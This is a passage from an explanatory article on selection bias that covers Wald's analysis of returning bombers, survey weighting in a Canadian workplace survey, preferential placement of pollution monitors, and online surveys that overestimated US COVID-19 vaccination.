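The result depends heavily on the share of hits assumed to land on each part of the plane. If the engines had taken 19% of the hits instead of 27%, a hit there would have been no more dangerous than average. Data from the returning planes alone cannot determine these shares, as Wald showed with a simple example. Suppose a plane has two areas and all the holes on the survivors are in the first. This could mean that no bullet ever hits the second area, or that every bullet that hits it is fatal. He suggested working out where hits fall from the known spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land.

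If neither is possible, the analyst can still find the lowest possible chance of surviving a hit to one part by assuming that hits there caused every loss. Assuming the 39 engine hits were on different planes, 39 of the 80 planes hit there would have returned even if engine hits caused all 41 losses, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is at least 49%. The same calculation for the fuselage, if its 78 hits were also on different planes, gives at least 66%. Either chance could be as high as 100%, so the analyst can't tell which part was more vulnerable without some knowledge of where hits fall.

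### What the records support

In the popular version of the story, officers planned to armour the places with the most holes, but Wald told them to armour the engines instead and they took his advice. Casselman found very little evidence for this. His records were Wald's memoranda and two brief mentions of work on aircraft vulnerability in a 1980 memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the research group. Neither mention names Wald. Casselman charitably described most of the rest of the story as "plausible reconstruction".

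The memoranda contain no recommendations about armour, though the last one comes close. It classifies hits by type of gun and part of the plane, using invented data for a mission in which 634 planes attack a target. In this example, a 20-millimetre cannon shell hitting the engines is the most dangerous, bringing the plane down 53% of the time, followed by a machine-gun bullet hitting the cockpit area, at 19%. Wald writes that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor" and help predict losses on a future mission.

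Casselman later added a postscript after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a short note that Wallis had published with the memoir. According to Wallis, the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald had good reason to assume that hits fell evenly over the aircraft, and inferred that vulnerable parts would show fewer of them on the planes that returned. Wallis was in a position to know, and his note supports the core of the story, which is the officers' naive inference and Wald's reason for rejecting it. But he was writing about 37 years later, and the note doesn't mention a confrontation, a recommendation or a bomber that received different armour.

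The memoranda were nearly lost. Around 1980, Wallis found a box of the group's papers while moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who threw out everything except Wald's work. The centre, now CNA, says analysts had by then applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. At DePoy's request, Marc Mangel prepared a version for a wider audience, and his 1984 article with Francisco Samaniego is the standard guide. Casselman takes the 400-plane example from both that article and Wald, and calls the equal-danger case unrealistically simple.

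Some later versions of the story are further from the records. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) describes researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses recommending armour where the holes were, but the centre's role was to publish the memoranda decades later. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who drew it around 2005 and showed it at web conferences. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, still presents the picture as the damage found on returning bombers. Wald's examples give only the number of hits in each broad part of the plane, so the positions of the dots cannot have come from them.

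### When the failures leave records

Survivorship bias is often easier to correct in finance than it was for Wald, who had to make an assumption about planes that nobody could inspect. A fund that closes leaves a record of its past returns, so the bias can be corrected with a fuller list of funds. Looking only at funds that exist today leaves out those that closed after doing badly. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites studies from the 1990s which found that this overstates mutual fund returns by between 1 and 2 percentage points a year. It also cites a 1997 study by Mark Carhart, which found that the apparent tendency of successful funds to keep succeeding largely disappeared after a correction for the missing funds.

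*Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) describes people who argue for borrowing to attend college by citing graduates' salaries but leave out those who borrowed and never graduated. A survey could find most of these non-graduates. The missing cases are harder to find in studies of trauma care, because patients who die before they reach the unit are not in its records. A researcher would have to trace those deaths through other records or assume how badly injured the missing patients were.

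## A workplace survey with unequal, known chances of selection

Wald had to estimate from the data each bomber's chance of reaching the inspectors. A statistical agency that runs a random survey sets the chances of selection itself and can publish them with the results. The selection may still be informative, because agencies often have good reason to favour units with large values, but an analyst can correct for it using the known chances.

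Statistics Canada first ran the Workplace and Employee Survey in 1999, giving workplaces unequal but known chances of selection. According to its *Guide to the Analysis of the Workplace and Employee Survey* (2006), the agency sorted business locations into 252 groups, or strata, by industry, region and estimated number of employees, and drew a random sample from each. It selected 9,043 locations in 1999, and the 6,322 that responded represented about 738,000 locations. Each location's sampling weight starts as the inverse of its chance of selection. If the agency picks two locations out of ten, each starts with a weight of 5.

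For his 2009 textbook, the statistician Wayne Fuller made a data set of 142 workplaces that imitates the 1999 survey. *Semiparametric adaptive estimation under informative sampling* (Morikawa, Terada and Kim, 2022) describes the sample as coming from three strata based on a variable closely related to payroll. *Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling* (Morikawa, Kim and Chang, 2026) analyses the data again. The weights range from 12 to 2,826, with half at 39 or less and a quarter at 743 or more. Because the data are an imitation, the results illustrate the methods and are not findings about Canadian employers.

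### Does payroll keep pace with staff numbers?

The regression of interest is a straight line in logarithms,

$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the log of workplace $i$'s payroll in dollars, $x_i$ is the log of its number of employees, and $e_i$ is an error. If $b = 1$, payroll rises in proportion to staff. If $b$ is below 1, larger workplaces pay less per employee.

The naive inference fits the line to the 142 workplaces without weights. The slope is 0.907 (standard error 0.032, 95% interval 0.845 to 0.969), so larger workplaces seem to pay less per head. Weighting each workplace by the inverse of its chance of selection gives a slope of 0.931 (standard error 0.052, 95% interval 0.829 to 1.033). The weighted interval includes 1, so an analyst can no longer rule out that payroll is proportional to staff. This is more because the interval widened than because the estimate moved.

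Weighting changes the height of the line more than its slope. For a workplace with 29 employees, the unweighted line predicts a payroll of about \$476,000, and the weighted line about \$392,000. If the weighted line is right, an official who used the unweighted line to budget for a subsidy on such payrolls would set aside 21% too much.

### Weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection

Suppose there are three workplaces, A, B and C, with payrolls of \$1 million, \$2 million and \$9 million, for a total of \$12 million. An agency always selects C and tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The inclusion probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the weights are 2, 2 and 1.

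| Sample | Weighted total | Sample average times three |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 × 1 + 9 = 11 | 15 |
| B and C | 2 × 2 + 9 = 13 | 16.5 |
| Average of the two | 12 | 15.75 |

The weighted total is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, $\sum y_i/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability and the sum runs over the sample. Workplace $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds $y_i$. This holds without a model of payrolls, as long as the probabilities are correct and greater than zero. They must be greater than zero because no weight can make up for leaving out a workplace that the agency would never have picked.

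An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. If the agency always selects A and tosses a coin to choose between B and C, the weighted total is either 1 + 4 = 5 or 1 + 18 = 19. The average is still 12, but each estimate is off by 7 instead of 1. Weighting works well when the units with large values are the most likely to be selected, and badly when a unit with a large value also has a large weight.

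For the regression, the analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - a - b x_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i w_i\,x_i\,(y_i - a - b x_i) = 0.$$

Each weighted sum estimates the corresponding sum over the whole population, so the fitted line estimates the one the analyst would get using data from every workplace.

*weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, gives Leslie Kish's rule of thumb for the precision that this costs. The effective sample size is

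$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

In the town whose health office sampled from a clinic register, 440 people had a weight of 5 and 260 a weight of 30, so the rule gives the 700 people an effective sample size of 408. The weighted estimate is actually about as precise as one from 835 people drawn at random, because the register separates a mostly ill group from a mostly healthy one. The rule would be correct if the register were unrelated to the illness. For the payroll slope, weighting does reduce precision. It raises the standard error from 0.032 to 0.052, which is what an unweighted analysis would get from about 54 workplaces instead of 142.

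### The distribution that the sample follows

Danny Pfeffermann and colleagues took another approach in 1998, which Sikov (2015), in *Bayesian Approach to Handling Informative Sampling*, sets out. They asked what distribution the sampled values follow, given the population's distribution and the way selection depends on the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

$$f_s(y \mid x) = f_p(y \mid x)\;\frac{E_p(\pi \mid x, y)}{E_p(\pi \mid x)}.$$

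Here $f_p$ is the population density and $f_s$ the density among sampled units. The numerator is the average inclusion probability of units with outcome $y$, and the denominator rescales the result. An analyst who knows the ratio can fit the population model by ordinary likelihood, using $f_s$ in place of $f_p$.

The weights in the sample are enough to estimate the numerator, because

$$E_p(\pi \mid x, y) = \frac{1}{E_s(w \mid x, y)},$$

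where $E_s$ is an average over sampled units. In the town, 280 of the 300 affected people tested had a weight of 5 and the other 20 had a weight of 30, an average of 6.67. The inverse is 15%, the inclusion probability of an affected resident. The 400 unaffected people had an average weight of 20, which gives 5%. With the weights, an analyst can therefore find the 3-to-1 ratio that the test results alone could not reveal.

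The method needs a model of how the average weight depends on the outcome. For the payroll data, Morikawa and colleagues assumed that the log of the average weight is linear in log payroll and log employment. They estimated that it falls by 0.56 for each unit of log payroll, so the expected inclusion probability is proportional to $e^{0.56y}$ among workplaces with equal staff. If the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying their density by this factor gives another normal density with a mean higher by $0.56\,\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$ at about 0.325, the shift is 0.18, so the corrected intercept is 9.84 instead of 10.02. The slope stays at 0.907.

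This slope is not evidence that selection had no effect on the slope. The weight model makes the shift the same at every staff level, so the correction could not have changed the slope whatever the data showed. In 2022, Morikawa and colleagues had used a different weight model on the same data, with a mixture of three strata, and got a slope of 0.847. The method can be much more precise than weighting when the weight model is right, but if the model is wrong, the estimate can be biased and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

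Sikov also points out that the sampled payrolls depend on the intercept and the shift only through their sum, so the two cannot be estimated separately from the payrolls alone. Pfeffermann and colleagues solved this identification problem by first estimating the selection model from the observed inclusion probabilities, then fitting the population model with those estimates held fixed.

### A posterior with weights as exponents

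A Bayesian who wants to use the weights without modelling them can follow Savitsky and Toth (2015), in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling*. They raise each sampled unit's likelihood to the power of its weight:

$$\hat\pi(\lambda \mid \text{data}) \propto \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \lambda)^{\tilde w_i}\right]\pi(\lambda).$$

Here $\pi(\lambda)$ is the prior and $\tilde w_i$ is the weight, rescaled so that the weights sum to the sample size $n$. They call the result a pseudo-posterior because the bracketed term is not the probability of any data.

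In the town, the rescaled weights are 0.35 for people on the register and 2.1 for the rest. The weighted count of affected people is 280 × 0.35 + 20 × 2.1 = 140, and the weighted count of unaffected people is 560. The pseudo-likelihood is therefore $\theta^{140}(1-\theta)^{560}$, which peaks at the correct 20%.

Savitsky and Toth, who work at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, wanted a method that works with any model, and their examples show why. One of the bureau's surveys oversamples workplaces in groups with high past injury rates, and states want to use it to find the causes of injuries. The pseudo-posterior needs only the weights of the sampled units, and ordinary Bayesian software can compute it with little modification. In their application to hiring and job separations, using the weights changed the estimates greatly.

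The method assumes that the population model is correct and that the inclusion probabilities are known and positive. It also assumes that units are selected nearly independently of one another, which is untrue of surveys that pick several people from one household. Williams and Savitsky (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling with Unattenuated Dependence*, proved that the method still converges on the truth under many clustered designs. They also built a design, based on sorting the population, for which it does not converge.

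The spread of the pseudo-posterior is less reliable than its centre. The town's interval runs from 17% to 23%, and any weights that led to 140 and 560 would give the same interval. If the register had been unrelated to the illness, the interval should have been 16% to 24%, to match the effective sample of 408. According to Morikawa and colleagues, such intervals generally cover the true value less often than they should unless the analyst adjusts them afterwards.

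### What the 2026 procedures change

Morikawa, Kim and Chang propose two procedures. The likelihood procedure starts from Pfeffermann's sample distribution but estimates the weight model and the population model together, in a single posterior. The posterior for the parameters of interest therefore includes uncertainty about how selection works, which it would not if the analyst fixed the weight model first. The procedure is still biased if the form of the weight model is wrong.

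The robust procedure addresses this bias, as well as the noise of inverse-probability weighting and the poor intervals of the pseudo-posterior. Workplace $i$ contributes

$$w_i\,q_i\,(S_i - m_i)$$

to an equation that the analyst solves for the parameters by setting the sum to zero. $S_i$ is the usual likelihood contribution, the derivative of the log-likelihood. The factor $q_i$ is a positive function of payroll and employment, and it works best when it is the inverse of the population's average weight at those values. It is small where weights tend to be large, so no single workplace dominates. Shrinking the weights in this way would normally bring the bias back, but $m_i$, the $q$-weighted average of $S$ that the model predicts at that staff level, removes it. This works for any choice of $q$, so a bad choice should cost only precision. For the intervals, the analyst gives the workplaces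 random extra weights, solves the equation again, and repeats this many times. The spread of the solutions is the posterior.

The authors also ran simulations with a true slope of 1 and samples of about 1,000 from populations of 10,000. The assumed weight model was correct in the easy scenario, but in the hard one selection depended on the variables in a wavy way that the model could not represent. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true slope.

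| Method | Payroll slope (standard error) | 95% interval | Easy scenario: error, coverage | Hard scenario: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.907 (0.032) | 0.845–0.969 | 0.054, 75% | 0.308, 0% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.931 (0.052) | 0.829–1.033 | 0.061, 91% | 0.072, 88% |
| Likelihood procedure | 0.907 (0.032) | 0.845–0.969 | 0.034, 94% | 0.488, 0% |
| Robust procedure, simple $q$ | 0.948 (0.040) | 0.868–1.024 | 0.034, 94% | 0.432, 70% |
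| Robust procedure, flexible $q$ | 0.961 (0.032) | 0.899–1.025 | 0.033, 95% | 0.024, 94% |

In the easy scenario, weighting has a larger typical error than ignoring selection, because the noise it adds outweighs the small bias it removes. In the hard scenario, the likelihood procedure does worse than no correction. The robust procedure with a simple $q$ also does badly there, because the theorem that it stays centred on the truth applies only to very large samples. The version that learns $q$ from the data with a flexible regression is the most accurate in both scenarios.

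On the payroll data, the flexible version is as precise as the unweighted regression but gives a higher slope, and its interval includes 1. The paper cautions against taking the short interval at face value. Its theory assumes that each workplace enters the sample independently, but this sample was stratified, and the public file does not identify each workplace's stratum. A sample of 142 is also small for a method that relies on large-sample theory.

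### Testing whether a design is informative

The health office could not test for informative selection using its results alone, but an analyst who has the survey weights can. The simplest test checks whether the weights correlate with the outcome. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a study of childcare enrolment, found negligible correlations but did not rely on them alone, because oversampling on other variables can hide a relationship between the weights and the outcome.

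Pfeffermann's 1993 test adds the weight to the regression as an extra explanatory variable and checks whether its coefficient is zero. The result depends on which other variables the model includes. In the childcare study, it reversed once the model accounted for how urban an area was and its racial composition. A later test by Pfeffermann and Michail Sverchkov correlates the weights with the regression's errors, then with the squares and perhaps the cubes of those errors. The correlation with the squares can reveal a design that favours unusually high and unusually low values equally, which would distort the spread of the outcome but not its average.

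Another test compares the weighted and unweighted estimates, $\hat b_w$ and $\hat b_u$. If the design is not informative, both estimate the same slope and

$$z = \frac{\hat b_w - \hat b_u}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat b_w) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat b_u)}}$$

is approximately a standard normal variable, so an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the payroll slope, $z = 0.024/0.041$, or about 0.6. For the height of the line at about 29 employees, using the standard errors from 2022, it is 0.193/0.102, or 1.9. Morikawa, Kim and Chang take the gap between the slopes, together with the wide range of weights, as a sign that the design is informative. The test gives little support for that on the slope and borderline support on the height. With 142 workplaces it could easily miss a real effect, so the result does not justify dropping the weights either.

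### Relying on the design or on a model

Statistics Canada tells users to apply the weights in every analysis and calls itself a strong advocate of "design based estimation". This approach treats payrolls as fixed numbers, so the only randomness comes from which workplaces the agency happens to sample. Probabilities refer to the other samples the agency might have drawn, and because it controls the draw, those probabilities do not depend on a theory of payrolls. The agency warns that estimates made without the weights "do not relate to a known population".

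In the model-based view, payrolls are the outcome of a random process, and the aim is to learn about that process. Roderick Little has argued that the model should include the design, for example through the strata. Selection is then ignorable, as it was for the sampler who had the clinic register. Savitsky and Toth object that analysts often receive only the weights, not the strata, as with Fuller's file. Adding strata can also change the question. In one of their examples, the analyst wants to find groups of employers that make similar reporting errors, and including strata in the model would interfere with the grouping.

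The two sides disagree most when the model is wrong. If the straight line holds for all workplaces and selection is ignorable, weighted and unweighted regressions estimate the same slope, and weighting only reduces precision. If the true relationship is curved, the weighted regression estimates the best straight line for all workplaces, and the unweighted one estimates the best line for a mixture with too many large workplaces. A defender of weights would say the weighted line at least describes a real population, and a modeller would reply that the analyst should fit a curve. Curvature can also produce a gap between the two estimates without any informative selection, so the comparison test cannot distinguish the two problems.

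Sikov notes that conclusions from the design-based view apply only to populations like the one surveyed. Extending them to the process behind the population requires strong assumptions about the design variables. In practice the design-based view needs a model too, because an agency chooses whom to approach but not who answers. Statistics Canada raises the weights of respondents to make up for non-respondents, which assumes the two groups are similar. In 2003, most non-respondents were owner-operators with no paid help. The agency also adjusts the weights to match employment totals from another survey, and in 2005 it revised four years of data after finding an error in that step. Estimates depend much more on such assumptions when the chances of taking part are unknown, as in the surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination.

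Some recent work brings the two approaches closer. Multilevel regression and poststratification is a model-based method that predicts the outcome for each type of person and averages the predictions, weighted by population counts. Survey statisticians check their weights by, for example, measuring how much each state's respondents contribute to the estimate. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) adapts such checks to this method.

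### Monitors placed where pollution is high or low

Informative sampling also occurs when researchers choose places instead of people or firms. An agency that puts air monitors where it expects dirty air will overestimate a region's average pollution, and one that prefers clean sites will underestimate it. Diggle, Menezes and Su call this preferential sampling in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010).

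They model the sites and the measurements through a shared unobserved field, $S(x)$, a smooth random surface that gives the departure from average pollution at each location $x$. The measurement at site $x_i$ and the density of sites at $x$ are

$$Y_i = \mu + S(x_i) + \text{noise}, \qquad \lambda(x) = \exp\{\alpha + \beta S(x)\}.$$

If $\beta$ is positive, sites are concentrated where pollution is high, and if it is negative, where pollution is low. If $\beta$ is zero, the locations carry no information about pollution, and the analyst can use the standard methods, which treat the locations as fixed. If $\beta$ is not zero, the absence of monitors in a place is evidence about pollution there, and the likelihood averages over the unseen parts of the field, as in Rubin's formula.

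Since the chance of selection is again proportional to the exponential of a normal variable, the bias has the same form as in the payroll regression. The average of $S$ at the monitored sites is $\beta\sigma^2$ instead of zero, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the field. If $\beta$ is 1 and the log of pollution has a variance of 0.25, pollution at the monitors is typically 28% higher than in the region as a whole.

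Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, proved that under this model and its extensions, ordinary least squares gives unbiased estimates of every regression coefficient except the intercept. An analyst studying how pollution changes with altitude or traffic can therefore ignore the preferential sampling. Estimating the average level requires correcting the intercept, but the analyst can estimate its bias without specifying how the sites depend on the field. If monitors cluster where pollution is high, sites with close neighbours have higher readings than isolated ones, and this difference at very short distances equals the bias in the intercept. The proof requires the field and the log of the site density to be jointly normal, which might not hold if an agency places monitors by following rules.

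Diggle and colleagues applied their model to lead in moss from Galicia, in northern Spain. Moss takes up metals mainly from the air, so it is a cheap way to monitor pollution. The data came from two surveys, with 63 measurements in 1997 and 132 in 2000. The 2000 sites lay on a nearly regular grid, so their locations had little to do with lead levels. The 1997 sites were much denser in the north, and Diggle and colleagues found that allowing for this materially changed their conclusions.

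Later papers disagree about the direction of the preference. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) describes the 1997 design as concentrated where high lead levels were expected. But *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling* (2020) reports that the densely sampled north had the lowest concentrations, and that the original analysis had found a significant negative effect. The correction depends on where the lead actually was, so the measurements matter more here than the planners' expectations.

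The 1997 sites were concentrated in low-lead areas, so the uncorrected 1997 average is too low. Comparing it with the 2000 figure would underestimate a fall in pollution or overestimate a rise. *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* (2025) refitted the 1997 data with a joint model and with a spatial version of inverse-probability weighting. Both predicted higher lead levels in the thinly sampled areas than the standard method did. *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling* (2022) found that three models gave similar maps for the 2000 survey, as expected because its sites formed a regular grid. However, the 2000 map is only a rough check on the corrected 1997 map, because lead levels could have changed between the surveys.

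## Surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination

Statistics Canada could publish each workplace's chance of selection because it drew the sample itself. In most surveys of the public, people decide whether to answer, so nobody knows each person's chance of being included, and usually nobody can measure the resulting error. Researchers could measure it for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In early 2021, several surveys asked adults whether they had received a vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled official counts of the doses given.

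Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with those counts. Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University jointly ran the largest, Delphi–Facebook. The US Census Bureau ran the second, the Household Pulse. The third was a poll by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos.

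| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 a round |
| Source of respondents | Random sample of active Facebook users, invited through their news feed | Random sample of the 81% of households for which the bureau had a mobile number or email address | Panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a random sample of addresses, with tablets and internet access for people who lack them |
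| Weighted by | Age, gender, state, other attributes known to Facebook | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, usually party |
| Approximate margin of error, May 2021 | ±0.2 points | ±0.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| Overestimate, May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The 95% margins of error allow for the precision lost through weighting but not for selection. The largest error was in the Facebook survey, which estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one dose, compared with 53% according to the CDC (Harvard, 2021). The official count could be slightly wrong. If it was off by 5% in either direction, the error was between 14 and 20 points for the Facebook survey and between 1 and 7 for Axios–Ipsos.

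Over the whole period, the Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, about as often as sound 95% intervals should. But a small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure.

### Three factors in the error

The analysis relies on an identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let $Y$ be 1 for a vaccinated adult and 0 for an unvaccinated one, and let $R$ be 1 for an adult who answers the survey and 0 for one who does not. If $n$ of the $N$ adults answer, the average of $R$ over the population is the sampled fraction, $f = n/N$. The share vaccinated in the sample, $\bar Y_n$, is the average of $R \times Y$ over all adults divided by $f$. Subtracting the true share, $\bar Y_N$, gives

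$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \frac{\text{average}(RY) - \text{average}(R)\,\text{average}(Y)}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation, $\rho$, multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. It is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to answer and zero if answering is unrelated to vaccination. The second factor grows as the sampled fraction shrinks, and $\sigma_Y$, the spread of the outcome, is largest when half the population is vaccinated. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

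For the Facebook survey, 250,000 responses from about 250 million adults make $f$ 1 in 1,000, so the second factor is 31.6. With 53% vaccinated, $\sigma_Y$ is 0.499. An error of 0.17 then requires

$$\rho = \frac{0.17}{31.6 \times 0.499} \approx 0.011.$$

A correlation of 0.011 looks negligible, but when only one adult in a thousand answers, it could not exceed 0.030, the value it would have if every respondent were vaccinated. The odds formula from the town with the health office gives a more intuitive measure. The odds of vaccination were 2.33 in the sample and 1.13 in the population, so vaccinated adults were about twice as likely to be in it. (The 70% is a weighted figure, so this is the imbalance that remained after weighting.)

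The correlation also depends on how many people answer. In the town, where affected residents were three times as likely to enter the sample, $\rho$ is 0.16 if the office tests 700 people and 0.05 if it tests 70. The second factor rises as $\rho$ falls, so the bias stays at 23 points. The identity therefore doesn't imply that a larger survey with the same kind of respondents gets closer to the truth.

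### What 250,000 answers were worth

A simple random sample of $m$ people typically misses the true share by about $\sigma_Y/\sqrt{m}$. Setting this equal to the Facebook survey's error gives the effective sample size:

$$m = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{(\text{error})^2} = \frac{0.249}{0.0289} \approx 9.$$

By the identity, the effective sample size $m$ is approximately $f/[(1-f)\rho^2]$. Bradley and colleagues' own estimate for April was also below 10, a 99.99% reduction from the actual sample size. The same calculation for May gives about 13 people for the Household Pulse and 140 for Axios–Ipsos. The Axios–Ipsos figure is rough because chance accounts for much of a small survey's error in any one round. Unlike $m$, Kish's effective sample size measures only the precision lost through unequal weights, not bias.

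Random sampling works well because it keeps $\rho$ tiny, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00006 for 250 million adults. The Facebook survey's correlation was 170 times that, so its error was 170 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. Meng shows that this multiple is always $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$, so for a given correlation it grows with the population, which he calls the law of large populations.

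As with the town's health office, a larger sample made the wrong figure look more certain. If the Facebook survey had reached only 25 people in the same way and found 70% vaccinated, its margin of error would have been 18 points, wide enough to include the true 53%. With 250,000 people, the interval ran from 69.8% to 70.2%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

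The same false precision can distort an average of several surveys. Weighting the three May estimates by sample size gives 69%, because the Facebook survey counts 250 times as much as Axios–Ipsos. Meng concludes that small, high-quality samples deserve far more weight than their size suggests. However, nobody can work out the right weights from the samples alone, because everyone in a sample has $R = 1$, so it contains no direct information about the correlation between $R$ and anything else. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, likewise notes that estimating $\rho$ takes outside information or modelling assumptions.

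### Why weighting left most of the error

Weighting by age, sex and state works if, within each combination of these traits, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Suppose half of the women in their thirties in Ohio are vaccinated, and the vaccinated ones are twice as likely to respond. Two-thirds of the respondents will then be vaccinated. If the survey has too few of these women, a larger weight corrects their share of the sample, but two-thirds of them are still vaccinated, because the weight multiplies vaccinated and unvaccinated women equally. For weighting to work, the data must be, in Rubin's terms, missing at random given the weighting variables. Pescott, Boyd and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments* that analysts can rarely guarantee such assumptions empirically.

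The Facebook survey also did not weight by education or race. In late March, people with no education beyond high school were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted Facebook sample. According to the Household Pulse, 39% of them were vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. Applying the Pulse's vaccination rates to both mixes of education suggests that the imbalance added about 3 points to the Facebook estimate, which was 11 points too high at the time. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

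Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and rural residence may explain some of the rest, since both are related to vaccination and to who takes part in surveys. Neither large survey asked about party or weighted by geography below the state level. To find out how much the weights mattered, the researchers reweighted the March Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender. The overestimate rose by 1 point, to 2, which is still far below 11. Removing the 21 respondents Ipsos had given internet access added half a point. This suggests most of the difference arose before weighting, in who joined the panel and who replied.

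### Which decisions the error could distort

In a state close to the herd immunity threshold, the level of immunity at which outbreaks die out, a 10-point error could be the difference between containment and exponential growth. Estimates at the time put the threshold at 70% to 80%. An official who trusted the Facebook figure could have thought that adult vaccination had reached the bottom of that range, when about 42 million of the people counted as vaccinated had not had a first dose.

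The official count was public, however, so nobody had to rely on a survey for that figure. The surveys had more influence on questions the CDC could not answer, such as how many unvaccinated people wanted a vaccine. Adults were either vaccinated, willing or hesitant, so overstating the first group by 17 points means understating the other two by a combined 17 points. Planners needed to know how to divide those points, because willing people need doses and appointments while hesitant people need persuading, but they could not tell from the official count. The surveys also differed on the split. In late March, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 points lower than the Household Pulse's, and as much as 16 points lower in some places.

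Since June 2021, the AP–NORC panel, another American survey, has weighted its COVID-19 results to match the CDC's count of vaccinated people, which removes the error in its estimate of uptake. The weighting would also correct its estimates of willingness and hesitancy if the unvaccinated people who answered had similar views on vaccination to those who did not answer, but the CDC's count can't be used to check this.

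### The reply from the survey's makers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied on behalf of the Delphi Group to an early version of the study, which had put the effective sample size at 20. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said it was meant to detect sudden rises in symptoms in individual cities or counties, not to measure levels. Detecting these rises required tens of thousands of answers a day. A roughly constant bias does little harm to this purpose. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill in their community followed officially reported case rates closely across states, though less so in the winter of 2020.

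Trends in vaccination are a harder test, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the error could grow without any change in who responds. In their example, adults fall into two groups of equal size, and the second group is half as likely to be vaccinated as the first and a quarter as likely to respond. If a share $v$ of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate is $0.5v + 0.5(v/2) = 0.75v$. The first group makes up four-fifths of respondents, so the survey's rate is $0.8v + 0.2(v/2) = 0.9v$, which is always 1.2 times the true rate. If the true rate rises from 10% to 50%, the survey's rate rises from 12% to 60%, and its error grows from 2 points to 10.

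This is a good argument against using $\rho$ to measure how well a survey is run, and Bradley and colleagues accept that a rising correlation need not mean that response behaviour has changed. But the example also weakens the defence, because the survey overstates the increase itself, at 48 points instead of 40. The survey would correctly show when vaccination sped up or slowed down, but not by how much. Bradley and colleagues add that the Delphi Group had published estimates of the level of uptake in its own reports.

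Reinhart and Tibshirani also considered an official who wants to rank the states so as to send help to those with the lowest vaccination rates. On 27 March, the Facebook survey ranked them poorly. Its rank correlation with the CDC figures was 0.31, meaning that it put about two-thirds of pairs of states in the right order, when guessing would get half. By May the correlation was 0.78, or about nine pairs in ten. The states had similar rates in March, so any survey would have had difficulty ranking them. In simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the Facebook survey did in March, over 70,000 to match it earlier in the year, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. For this purpose the survey was equivalent to a random sample of far more than nine people, though by summer that sample was still less than a tenth of the survey's nominal size.

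Their last objection is that respondents may have answered falsely. If an intimidating interviewer got everybody in a random sample to say they were vaccinated, the formula would produce a large $\rho$ without any selection bias. The two large surveys asked respondents directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that this made it easier for unvaccinated people to be honest. No experiment had compared the wordings on the same population, so some of the 17 points could be due to misreporting, in which case vaccinated people were less than twice as likely to take part. The effective sample size of nine still measures the total error, whatever its causes.

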